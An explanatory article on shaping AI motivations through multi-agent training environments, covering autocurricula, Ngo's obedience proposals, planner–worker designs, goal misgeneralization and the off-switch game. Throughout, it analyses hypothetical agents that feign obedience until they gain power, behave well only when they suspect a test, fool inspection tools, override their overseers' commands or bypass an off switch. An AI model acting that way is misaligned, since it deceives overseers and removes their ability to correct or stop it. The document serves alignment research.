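# Shaping AI motivations through the design of multi-agent training environments

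## Why some safety researchers turned from rewards to training environments

A multi-agent training environment is a simulated world in which several AI agents learn at the same time and affect one another's success. Researchers built many of these in the late 2010s, from board games to simple physical playgrounds, mostly to find out how capable the agents would become. Around 2020, a few people in AI safety became interested in using them to shape agents' motivations. Because the agents learn much from each other, a designer might be able to make them cooperative, obedient or honest by arranging whom they meet, what they can see and whose help they need, without rewarding those traits directly. The resulting proposals were speculative, and nobody has tried most of them in their original form.

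### Reward, policy and the presence of others

The underlying method is reinforcement learning (RL). A system acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that it earns more reward in future. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. For example, an agent on a small grid where apples grow might receive a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. At first its policy is close to random. When a series of moves ends at an apple, the algorithm makes those moves slightly more likely in similar positions. After enough repetitions, the agent walks straight to the nearest apple and learns little more.

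When a second learning agent is added to the same grid, walking to the nearest apple may no longer be the best policy, even though the reward rule hasn't changed, because the rival may get there first. The first agent may get more reward by guarding a cluster of apples or blocking the rival, which then has to learn a response. This is multi-agent training, in which several learning agents share an environment and affect each other's rewards. The reward rule has no term for blocking, so the incentive to block comes from the other agent's behavior. This kind of incentive is a social pressure.

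### Challenges that the agents make for each other

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) called this escalation an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises by itself because the agents keep adapting to one another. Their example starts with a solitary game on a Go board, in which one player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. If an opponent places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. They offered autocurricula as an answer to what they called the "problem problem", the labour of building ever more environments by hand for AI systems to learn from.

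Competition is the obvious source of such challenges, but Leibo and colleagues thought cooperation could also supply them. They pointed to social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate, as when several herders overgraze a shared pasture. A group can respond by punishing those who take too much. But punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, so each member would rather leave it to someone else, and solving one dilemma creates another.

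They did not claim that the sequence always leads to improvement. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through the same three strategies forever. Self-play, which trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, has the same problem when the agent forgets how to beat opponents it used to beat. Designers therefore usually keep a large and varied stock of old opponents for the agent to train against.

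The best-known demonstration came from OpenAI in the same year. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) had two small teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. For the first 40% of each episode the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them; seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents were not directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

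At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were dragging boxes together into forts and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to push ramps up to the forts and climb in. After 10 million more, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the arena before the seekers could move. Baker and colleagues had expected the progression to end there. But at around 380 million episodes, the seekers began to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the fort. This worked only because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box before the seekers could use one.

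Baker and colleagues tested whether what the hide-and-seek agents had learned would transfer to five new tasks in the same kind of world. They trained the agents further on each task and compared them with agents starting from scratch and agents whose earlier training had rewarded exploration. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks. Another task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Although hiders build shelters in hide-and-seek, these agents learned the task a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, and reached the same final score. Baker and colleagues conjectured that useful ways of representing the world had transferred, but that the skills themselves were too entangled with the old game to reuse. The five tasks measured competence but did not test what the agents would pursue when they had a choice, which is what a safety researcher would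 most want to know.

### Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, drew out the implications for safety in *Multi-agent safety* (2020). He began by arguing that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities, requires a sequence of tasks that brings out general cognitive skills, and that designing this curriculum by hand may be very hard. Autocurricula in large simulated worlds would automate the design, and the human species is some evidence that this approach can work.

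Suppose a group of agents in such a world earn reward by gathering virtual food, which puts them in competition. To gather more, they might work out the physics of the simulation, invent a way to communicate, or form alliances. They might also learn to amass resources, which are useful for almost anything. None of these behaviours is rewarded directly. Ngo expected researchers to choose unimportant rewards like this deliberately, because food is easy to count, while the beginnings of a language are hard to recognise, let alone score. If he was right, the agents' most intelligent behaviour would depend more on their interactions with one another than on the particular reward function. The same would be true of their motivations, which are learned tendencies to pursue some outcome across many situations, including ones that never came up in training.

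One remedy would be a second reward term that penalises bad behaviour. Safety researchers were already working on scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge. Ngo objected that these methods are meant for tasks that somebody wants done well. The agents' tasks correspond to nothing people care about and exist only to exercise general skills, so a supervisor has no standard for judging the agents' behaviour. For example, it is unclear whether anything bad has happened when one simulated forager drives another off a patch of simulated berries.

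The remaining option is to wait until the agents start real work and correct them then. Ngo argued against this with an analogy to human evolution. Machine learning often starts with a long pretraining phase, which builds general abilities, followed by a shorter fine-tuning phase, which adapts them to particular tasks. In Ngo's analogy, natural selection was humanity's pretraining. It gave our ancestors abstraction, long-term memory and an understanding of other minds, along with a set of basic drives. Natural selection directly favoured almost none of today's jobs, yet a person can learn to do one well in only a few years, and the basic drives stay largely intact during that time.

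Ngo imagined an agent that had come to want resources for their own sake, because having them had been useful throughout pretraining, and that was then fine-tuned to run a company, where nobody wants it to hoard them. The agent could lose the old goal, or it could keep the goal and work out that the best way to serve it is to look obedient until it has more power. Ngo thought the second outcome was more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires training to undo a goal it had reinforced over a very long period. In either case, the agent would look like a good chief executive from the outside.

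Ngo was asking how training gives an agent its goals, whereas Nick Bostrom's better-known claim, that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources, is about an agent that already has a goal.

Some steps of the argument have better support than others. Hide-and-seek is decent evidence that agents in a social world learn things their reward does not specify. For the persistence of motives, Ngo offered only the analogy, which has a weakness. A person's schooling does not change the genome, while fine-tuning changes the same network weights that pretraining set, so human drives may survive later learning better than an AI system's would. The worry remains because, if the obedient agent and the pretender act identically throughout fine-tuning, they earn the same reward, which provides no basis for selecting one over the other.

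Ngo returned to the subject in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), though he warned that he did not believe all eight as stated. He called multi-agent training one of the most dangerous ways to build AGI, because competition between humans plausibly gave rise to deception, manipulation and the desire for power. He also thought it might make new safety techniques possible. A commenter pointed out that honesty arose among competing humans too, and this is roughly the hope behind the proposals, that designers can shape the pressures that can make an agent dangerous. Ngo also cited *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) for the claim that in open-ended environments, which keep generating new challenges, incentives depend on the reward function in ways that are hard to predict. As a contrast, he gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model,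 which learned language because it was trained on language, whereas humans acquired it as a by-product of selection for reproductive success.

Over the next few years, the main route to capable AI became models like GPT-3, which get their general abilities by predicting enormous amounts of human text. Developers used RL after this training to adapt and extend what the models had learned. Most researchers no longer expected general intelligence to emerge from simulated societies of foragers.

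The worry about open-ended systems continued after that change. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, lists loss of predictability among the problems that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to handle on their own.

### What a designer can change

Ngo called his techniques "speculative brainstorming" in the introduction to the series of posts *Shaping safer goals*, and said he was not confident in any of them. These and related techniques differ mainly in what the designer changes.

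The most direct way to encourage a trait is to reward it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes an environment where cooperation and honesty are advantageous, modeled on the evolutionary forces that made humans cooperative. It treats a direct reward for following human instructions as an addition to that environment. Ngo himself proposed such a reward.

A designer can also leave the reward alone and make a structural modification, a change to who sees, knows or can do what, in the hope of changing what agents learn to want. In the hide-and-seek arena, locks belonged to the whole team, so any hider could undo a teammate's lock. Baker and colleagues found that giving each agent its own locks could drastically increase the experience the agents needed. With less variation between arenas, fewer of the six stages appeared. These were effects on skill, and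 whether structural changes affect motives as strongly is a separate question.

The remaining option is to choose an agent's partners, and biologists had already worked out some of the theory. In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argued that altruism needs assortment to spread, meaning that cooperators must encounter cooperation from others more often than defectors do.

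A simplified version of their model has individuals interacting in pairs. A cooperator pays a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, and *p*₂ the probability that a defector's partner is one. On average a cooperator ends up with *p*₁*b* − *c* and a defector with *p*₂*b*, so cooperators do better, and altruism spreads, when

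(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *b* > *c*.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the gap between the two probabilities has to exceed one third. If pairs form at random the gap is zero and cooperators lose, however large the benefit. (Fletcher and Doebeli's own model has groups sharing a common pot, and a cooperator gets back part of what it puts in, so their *p*₁ also counts the help it gives itself.)

*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions* (Iyer and Killingback, 2020) describes a convenient way to set the gap. Each individual meets its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets someone at random, which makes the gap equal to *r*. If 30% of a population cooperate and *r* is 0.4, cooperators meet other cooperators 58% of the time and defectors meet them 18% of the time, a gap of 0.4. Cooperators then average a payoff of 0.74 and defectors 0.54. If *r* is only 0.2,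 defectors do better, averaging 0.72 against 0.32 for cooperators.

In nature, it is hard to find out what makes cooperators receive more cooperation than defectors. Relatives living close together will produce this difference, but Fletcher and Doebeli showed with a thought experiment that kinship isn't necessary. Two different genes each make a bacterium produce a helpful enzyme, and an experimenter always pairs carriers of one gene with carriers of the other, and non-producers with each other. Both genes spread, although no carrier ever helps another carrier of its own gene. Someone who runs a multi-agent training environment can pair agents in the same way, because the program controls who meets whom. The agents could also choose their own partners. In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Bergstrom analyses players who do this using imperfect cues about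 who is a cooperator. Even random pairing is enough if the agents meet repeatedly and practise reciprocity, cooperating only with those who cooperate, since reciprocators then receive more cooperation than defectors do.

The biological models assume fixed types that leave more or fewer offspring, whereas an RL agent changes its own policy as it learns. Assortment matters for such an agent only if its actions affect how it is treated, for instance because the program matches agents by their past behaviour. An agent can then learn to cooperate solely to get better partners, and it would have no reason to keep cooperating in a setting without such matching.

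## Rewarding obedience to human instructions in a simulated world

Ngo's main suggestion in *Multi-agent safety* was to have humans, or avatars standing in for them, give the agents instructions while the agents forage and compete in the simulation. An agent would receive a large reward for carrying out an instruction and a large penalty for ignoring it. The reward for gathering food would stay in place, because it drives the autocurriculum. Nobody seems to have trained agents in quite this way, so the case for and against the idea rests on argument and on experiments run for other purposes.

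This proposal is the closest to ordinary reward design, because the reward includes a term for the trait the designer wants. That trait, obedience, is an unusual choice. A supervisor can tell whether an agent followed an instruction even if they have no standard for judging simulated foraging. Ngo described his approach as "one level up" from standard oversight. People would use it to reinforce a general motivation to obey humans, then rely on that motivation when the agent starts real work.

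### Why the instructions should be unwelcome

Suppose a person tells an agent to pick the berries in the next field. An agent that wants to obey will go, and so will an agent that only wants berries. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. Ngo therefore wanted the instructions to conflict often with what the agents already want, which would weaken the correlation between reward and any behavior other than following instructions.

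The reward gap between an obedient agent and a berry-seeker depends on how often instructions conflict with picking berries. Suppose obeying earns 10 points, disobeying loses 10, and each berry is worth 1. If the instruction is to leave five ripe berries on the bush, the obedient agent earns 10 points, while the berry-seeker picks them anyway and scores −5, which is 15 points worse. If the instruction is to pick the berries, both agents earn 15. When half of all instructions are unwelcome to the berry-seeker, it trails by an average of 7.5 points per instruction. When only one in a hundred is unwelcome, it trails by 0.15, a difference that noise in training could easily hide.

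*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proved a general version of this point. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In the paper's running example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that has learned to go to the cheese, because the two behave differently only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

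Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training gets within 0.02 of the best possible average score but no closer. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes, the corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may well settle on it. Now suppose that 90% of the mazes it meets later have the cheese elsewhere, and that going to the corner costs more than 0.5 in each of them. The mouse then scores more than 0.45 below the best possible average. The theorem shows that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing mazes in training is no larger than training's margin of error, but not how often it will.

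The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the mazes. The agent's regret in a maze is the gap between the best possible score and its own. The adversary looks for the mazes with the highest regret, and the agent trains to make this worst case as small as possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse follows it. A policy that can see the whole maze could in principle have no regret anywhere, so any policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of that ideal has an average regret of at most 0.02 on every mix of mazes, including the mix it meets after training. In grid-world experiments, existing methods that approximate this were more robust than training on a fixed random mix, but they still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

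This suggests that a designer following Ngo's proposal should keep searching for the instructions each agent is most inclined to disobey, instead of writing a fixed list in advance. The guarantee holds only if the distinguishing situations are available during training and the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both, but acknowledge that reward functions may go wrong in these rare cases.

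Ngo also thought it might help to include instructions that people would hate to see carried out in reality. If the simulated humans only asked for things like bridges and medicine, an agent could earn full reward by doing whatever usually benefits people. Such an agent could refuse an order to stop if it judged that stopping would do harm. An instruction to burn down a full simulated granary would distinguish this agent from an obedient one without leaving any real person hungry.

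### Why obedience might generalize

Ngo acknowledged that his approach relies heavily on agents extending the concept of obedience from simulated chores to real tasks. He thought any safety proposal competitive with less careful methods would have to rely on generalization somewhere. He hoped obedience would be unusually easy to generalize because it builds on concepts that agents may acquire anyway when they live among others. He did not list these concepts, but they presumably include the idea that another agent wants something and can communicate it. He also expected structural modifications to help, such as separating the agent that plans from the agent that acts.

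For the same reason, Ngo wanted the commands to come clearly and directly from humans. Natural selection favored humans who passed on more of their genes, either through their own children or by helping relatives, but people did not evolve to want this directly. Ngo's explanation was that genetic fitness is too abstract a concept for human motivational systems to acquire easily. A plain order from a person is much more concrete, so an agent might more easily come to care about doing what that person asks.

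This is a reasonable argument that agents can learn the concept of obedience. It gives less reason to think they will adopt obedience as a goal, because an agent that obeys for personal gain needs to understand instructions just as well.

One commenter on *Multi-agent safety* also pointed out that if agents obey a voice from the sky, any of them can exploit the others by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The others will learn to distrust any instruction that doesn't exactly match the format of the genuine ones. This social pressure works against the generalization Ngo needs, since real people phrase their requests in many ways. A designer could give the humans a channel that agents cannot imitate, but then the agents might learn to obey the channel rather than the humans.

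The same commenter had a more familiar worry about automatic scoring. If the order is to jump and a program scores each agent by how long it stays off the ground, the agents will learn to jump off cliffs or climb trees. Human judges would notice, but a long training run contains far more instructions than people could check. Ngo's proposal has the same problem as ordinary reward design because it rewards the desired trait directly.

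### Adding an inspection after training

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, assessed a related plan in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The environment in his version favors honesty, cooperation, and corrigibility (tolerating or even assisting with human corrections and safeguards). After training, people inspect the model for deceptive or catastrophic behavior using transparency tools, which help people see what is going on inside a neural network, and adversarial training, which involves searching for inputs that make the model misbehave. Hubinger cautioned that the proposals' advocates might describe them differently.

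Hubinger judged each proposal by four criteria, and this one did not clearly pass any of them. The first was outer alignment, meaning whether people would like a model that was really trying to achieve the training objective. That depends entirely on which behavior does best in the environment. If corrigible, honest and cooperative agents do best in the long run, the proposal passes. But Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to work out which behavior does best in a complex multi-agent world, especially one as complex as the environment in which humans evolved. A designer could try to isolate whatever made our ancestors cooperative and reproduce only that, but would first have to know what it was.

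Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the objective. A group of agents might instead settle into some other stable pattern of behavior, which the inspection is meant to catch. Hubinger borrowed a comparison from Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Olah likened such a check to a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot, because developers who find something wrong can throw the model away and start again. Hubinger thought an inspection could plausibly expose a model that had learned a proxy, like the mouse that goes to the corner, but was unlikely to expose a deceptive model, which would be trying to fool the tools. To prevent deception, developers would probably have to build the checks into training. The plan allows for this, but Hubinger's basic version leaves it out.

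Hubinger divided the practical side into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a developer with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. RL in a rich simulated world needs a great deal of fresh experience and learns slowly from it, so he expected that it could cost much more than simple language modeling. Features that make the environment safer could also make it harder to simulate. These drawbacks would not matter if powerful AI required RL, but he considered that an open question and noted that a model might instead acquire agency by imitating humans. The later success of language models counts against the plan's training competitiveness.

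Performance competitiveness concerns whether the finished system could do the work people want from AGI. To produce such a system, the environment would have to reward good decision-making, question-answering, learning ability and perhaps fine motor control. Whether it would do so raises what Hubinger called "highly non-trivial questions". Developers could combine simulated and real-world training, but they would still need the right incentives for every kind of work they wanted the system to do.

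### Obedience as a goal or as a means

Hubinger also warned that rewarding agents for following instructions could produce agents that obey only because they believe it will help them acquire more resources. This is instrumental obedience, as opposed to intrinsic obedience, where an agent follows instructions for their own sake. The two may be impossible to tell apart until obeying no longer helps the agent acquire resources.

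A commenter on *Multi-agent safety* explained how agents could learn to obey instructions only as a means to their existing goals. Ngo had argued, about the chief executive, that an extra inference is easier to learn than a new goal, and the commenter saw no reason why instruction training should be different. If the agents already want to survive and gather resources when the instructions begin, they only need to learn that following instructions helps with both. The commenter added that this is the inner alignment problem, which affects many other proposals too.

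Ngo agreed that it was a concern but hoped the two cases would differ greatly. Training an agent to be a chief executive might begin 99% of the way through its development, whereas training it to follow instructions might begin at 20%. He wrote that even 99% was probably too low for the human equivalent, because the last 10,000 years of civilization are much less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. (If mammals are about 200 million years old, the share is around 0.005%.) He also pointed out that instructions in a simulation can oppose whatever the agent initially wanted. That is much harder to arrange for a chief executive, whose instructions have to be good for the company.

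The percentages were illustrations, and nobody knows what an agent would want 20% of the way through such training. Gathering resources is useful from the first episode, so a desire for them could be among the earliest things an agent learns, and the food reward would keep reinforcing it after the instructions began. On the other hand, an agent early in training might not be able to work out that obedience helps it get resources in the long run. Training could then establish intrinsic obedience before the agent was capable of obeying only to get resources. But if the connection is simple, such as people handing out food to obedient agents, even a crude learner could pick it up.

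Language models provide some indirect evidence on timing. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They trained one group of models only on safe text. For three other groups, they began adding material made from harmful text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, and used only safe text before that. They rewrote some harmful passages to explain why the content was dangerous, and turned the most harmful ones into conversations in which someone refuses a request. In one version of the experiment, they also marked harmful passages with a special tag.

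With ordinary text generation, the models whose safety material began at 20% or 60% were the safest at the end of pretraining, and those that never received it were the least safe. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, so the group with no safety material in pretraining is roughly equivalent to Ngo's agent that gets its safety training at the very end. The models that started at 20% or 60% resisted adversarial prompts better than both this group and the models that started at 0%. Starting at 0% was best only with a search method that drops a continuation when the model predicts that the harmful-content tag will come next.

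These results support Ngo's view that the timing of training can matter, but not a simple rule that earlier is better. They also don't separate timing from quantity, since models that started safety training earlier saw more safety material in total. The comparison with Ngo's agents is loose because Sam and colleagues measured how often models produced harmful text, which reveals little about why a model refuses. Their models were also trained on harmless text before the safety material was introduced, whereas Ngo's agents would have spent the first 20% of training competing for resources.

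His point about unwelcome instructions is stronger, but it works best against shortsighted agents. Suppose a person tells two agents to hand over their whole harvest. One wants to obey. The other has worked out that people let trusted agents run the granary, and that whoever runs it can eventually take everything in it. Both hand over the harvest and earn the reward. However unwelcome the instruction is, the two agents will behave the same way as long as obedience serves the second agent's plans.

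They would behave differently only when disobedience was actually the better way to get resources, for example when nobody was left who could take the granary back. A designer can simulate that situation and penalize any agent that takes advantage of it. But an agent that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, so training may never include a version of the situation that the agent believes is real. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say their approach may need different assumptions if no distinguishing situation is available before deployment.

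The objection assumes that RL can add an inference more easily than it can create a new goal, which nobody has shown. An agent that obeys as a means to other goals has to keep working out whether obedience still serves them, and it will sometimes get this wrong. An agent that simply wants to obey avoids these mistakes, so training might favor it. Frequent unwelcome instructions should increase this advantage, because they give the calculating agent more chances to disobey by mistake and be penalized. It is unknown whether the advantage would be large enough to matter, and it would shrink as the calculating agent became more capable.

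### When the simulation ends

An agent can also be instrumentally obedient without any plan for gaining power. A commenter on *Multi-agent safety* suggested that training might select agents that want to live and know that disobedience will get them killed. Outside the simulation, where this is no longer true, they would lose that fear. Such agents wouldn't have deceived anyone, since their belief was correct during training.

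This failure seems easier to detect than a long-term plan, because testers can remove the penalties and see whether the agents still obey. But it is harder to train away, because RL strengthens obedience only when the reward depends on it, so it cannot directly teach an agent to obey when the reward doesn't. A designer could keep the agents uncertain about which instructions affect their reward, and they might then obey every instruction to be safe. But they would still be obeying out of fear, and could stop once they were confident that disobedience would not be penalized.

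Agents might also learn to cooperate with the wrong group. Hubinger worried that even a successful incentive to cooperate might produce agents that are "cooperative with each other but not very cooperative with us", and compared this to how humans might treat aliens who were very different from us. The worry applies most clearly to his own version, in which cooperation develops among the agents. Ngo's instructions come from humans, which should help. But if human time is expensive, software-controlled avatars will have to give most of the instructions, and the agents might learn to obey those avatars. An engineer typing a request has little in common with an avatar giving orders in a simulated world. Using many kinds of avatars, and some real people, would teach the agents to obey a broader range of figures, but nobody knows how much variety would be enough.

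### Following the words or the wishes

Another commenter asked whether intent alignment, where an agent does what a person wants, would be a better goal than obedience, where it does what the person told it to do. Ngo replied that he meant obedience to the spirit of an instruction and not just the wording, which makes the two fairly similar. He preferred the word "obedience" because it suggests less agency. He thought an agent that tries to do what people want might act before anyone has asked. The commenter had been imagining the opposite problem, an agent with too little initiative to ask a clarifying question.

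This answer is hard to reconcile with the instructions that nobody would give in reality. To follow the spirit of a request, an agent has to fill in what the person left unsaid, using its knowledge of what people usually want. Someone who asks for a clear path through a forest probably doesn't want the agent to burn down the village in the way. But the order to burn the granary is meant to teach the agent that an instruction takes priority over people's usual preferences. An agent could learn both lessons by using those preferences to interpret unclear instructions and setting them aside when an instruction is explicit. However, this rule is more complicated than "do what humans say", and an agent that followed it would be willing to carry out any harmful order that someone stated clearly enough.

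A later commenter suggested that when an order would lead to the agent's own death, the agent should follow its survival instinct unless a more specific order overrides it. The commenter noted a similar problem with orders that call for antisocial behavior in a usually cooperative environment. An agent sent to fetch something from across a ravine should look for a bridge before it considers jumping. If it receives the same large reward for every instruction it carries out, it may never learn when to hesitate before obeying.

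## Separating the agent that plans from the agent that acts

In a follow-up post in the *Shaping safer goals* series, Ngo replaced the direct reward for obedience with a structural modification. He proposed dividing the work between two agents so that one could succeed only by listening to the other, which makes their dependence on each other the incentive. This approach excited him most, though he wasn't sure it would work, and nobody seems to have trained agents on the full design.

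Ngo had considered a simpler option, making each agent's reward depend partly on how well the others do. He expected this to produce cooperation more easily than changes to the environment would. But resources are useful for helping others as well as oneself, so agents trained this way might still come to want them. Any competition left in the environment would also reward agents for beating their rivals. He wanted a way to train agents whose only goal was to fulfill the goals of others.

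### A worker that never sees the task

In Ngo's design, a planner receives detailed instructions in ordinary language for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker can help, but it never sees the instructions and receives only short commands and feedback from the planner. Both agents receive the same reward. For example, the planner's instructions might be to build a bridge wide enough for carts without cutting down the orchard beside the river, while the worker receives only "stone", "further left" and "stop".

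Ngo wanted a very wide range of tasks, so that the only skill useful in all of them would be working out what the planner wants and doing it. If every task were to build a bridge, the worker could learn to build bridges and ignore the planner. He also wanted the instructions to change in the middle of an episode. Otherwise the worker could guess the goal from the first few commands and stop listening. If the task changes from building the bridge to taking it down, a worker that has stopped listening loses reward. Each worker should also train with many planners, so that it doesn't learn to obey just one.

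The variety of tasks also has to discourage other motives. Timber is useful for bridges, houses and boats, so a worker could come to want timber for its own sake. As with the unwelcome instructions, some tasks must make gathering timber a worse strategy than obeying. Ngo left producing such tasks to whatever process generates the environments. Human overseers would no longer have to look for each unwanted correlation themselves, but the generator would need to be very thorough. The adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to choose mazes is one way to automate this search.

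Ngo hoped that each agent would be safe when used separately, even if the pair was very good at pursuing goals. This is more plausible for the worker than for the planner, because the planner learns to pursue complicated tasks and direct others, and the division of labor gives it no new reason to care about the instructions it receives. The problem matters less if developers keep only the worker and have a person do the planning.

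### Making commands worth following

Drawing on the pressures that made humans more or less obedient, Ngo suggested other changes that might encourage obedience, including specialization. An agent that can affect the world only in a few limited ways has more reason to follow someone with a wider view. A worker that sees more than the planner and is also more intelligent may sometimes earn more reward by overriding a command, but one that sees only its immediate surroundings usually does better by obeying. Ngo thought specialization might also arise without a designer's help in large groups of agents that communicate well.

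Another change was to make agents depend on knowledge that others pass on. An agent that can't discover enough by itself has to listen to others, much as people rely on what earlier generations learned. Designers could strengthen this pressure by giving agents a permanent record that is easy to read and write, which humans had to invent laborious techniques to create. However, an agent can listen to others without obeying them. An agent that follows a demonstrator to food has learned whom to copy, but it may stop copying once it knows the way.

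Ngo also suggested tasks that need many agents to act together. If a stone takes twenty agents to lift, an agent that goes off on its own achieves nothing, so it does better to follow a central planner. One agent's disobedience can also deprive the other nineteen of their reward, so they might learn to detect and punish it. As with obedience based on fear of a human overseer, it is unclear whether obedience that depended on this punishment would last once the other agents were gone.

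### When the worker knows better

An example shows how much specialization matters. Suppose the worker reaches a fork in a tunnel and must turn left or right to find ore, with both directions equally likely. The planner's command is right 90% of the time, and the worker's own independent evidence is right 60% of the time. The chance that the planner is right and the worker wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. When they disagree, the odds therefore favor obeying the planner by 6 to 1.

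If the worker's evidence is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the planner and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for the worker. The odds now favor overriding the command by about 2 to 1. A worker that trusts its own evidence finds the ore 95% of the time, compared with 90% for an obedient worker.

The shared reward depends only on whether the pair finds the ore, so when the worker's own evidence is weak, training favors a worker that obeys the planner. But it equally favors a worker that follows whichever source is more reliable. These two workers behave identically until the worker's evidence becomes better than the planner's, which could easily happen when developers deploy a more capable system. Adding such cases to training would not help, because the shared reward would then favor overriding the planner. To teach the worker to obey even when its own evidence is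 better, the designer would have to reward obedience directly, as in Ngo's earlier proposal.

The design is stronger when the worker doesn't know the goal. A more capable worker may see further down the tunnel, but it still has to learn from the planner whether the goal is ore or water. Once it has learned this, it might disobey a command that it thinks serves the goal badly.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyzed this situation with a human giving the orders. In their model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. For a car journey, the features might be speed, cost and noise. The human knows the weights and the robot does not. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. The human makes mistakes, and the probability of ordering an action *a* is proportional to

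exp(*Q*(*a*) / *β*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to the human. When *β* is close to zero, the human almost always orders the best action. As *β* grows, the orders become more random.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot can do better by using the whole history of orders to estimate how much weight the human gives each feature of an action, then choosing the action that looks best. If someone has asked for the fastest route on twenty mornings and today asks for one that is slower and no better in any other way, the order is probably a mistake. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned the weights, until it followed only orders that were best.

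In this model the weights never change, so the robot eventually has little left to learn from the human. Ngo's changing instructions should prevent that during training, because whatever the worker learns about the current goal soon goes out of date. Real people's preferences are more stable, so a worker that served the same person for years could learn them well enough to start overruling that person. It would have had little chance to do this in training.

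It is especially risky for a robot to overrule its owner if it misunderstands what the owner cares about. If the owner cares about noise but the robot's model includes only speed and cost, an order to take the quiet route will look like a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be but still learned to do well. As a safeguard, the researchers had a robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain them, and keep obeying if the model couldn't. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

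Work on robots often treats some disobedience as desirable. *When Robots Say No* (2025) introduces a benchmark that measures the harm of blind obedience by including a robot that carries out every command. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity, and the robot can comply, refuse, or offer to fetch a dolly. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines can also be wrong to refuse, so human operators should not always accept a refusal.

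### Uncertainty and the off switch

Safety researchers want AI systems to obey an order to stop more than any other order. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that wants what is best for a person would let that person switch it off. The robot has a plan but doesn't know for certain whether it is good. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch; propose the plan and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth zero.

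Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the person always makes the right choice, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The robot therefore prefers to wait and leave the switch alone.

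If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 6.8. It remains better than acting until the person is wrong a third of the time. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, any chance of a mistake makes waiting worse. At a 10% error rate, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. (These numbers use a fixed error rate for simplicity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' imperfect human is less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake.)

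A robot that is certain what a person wants will defer to them only if they never make the wrong choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to make a good decision about stopping it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

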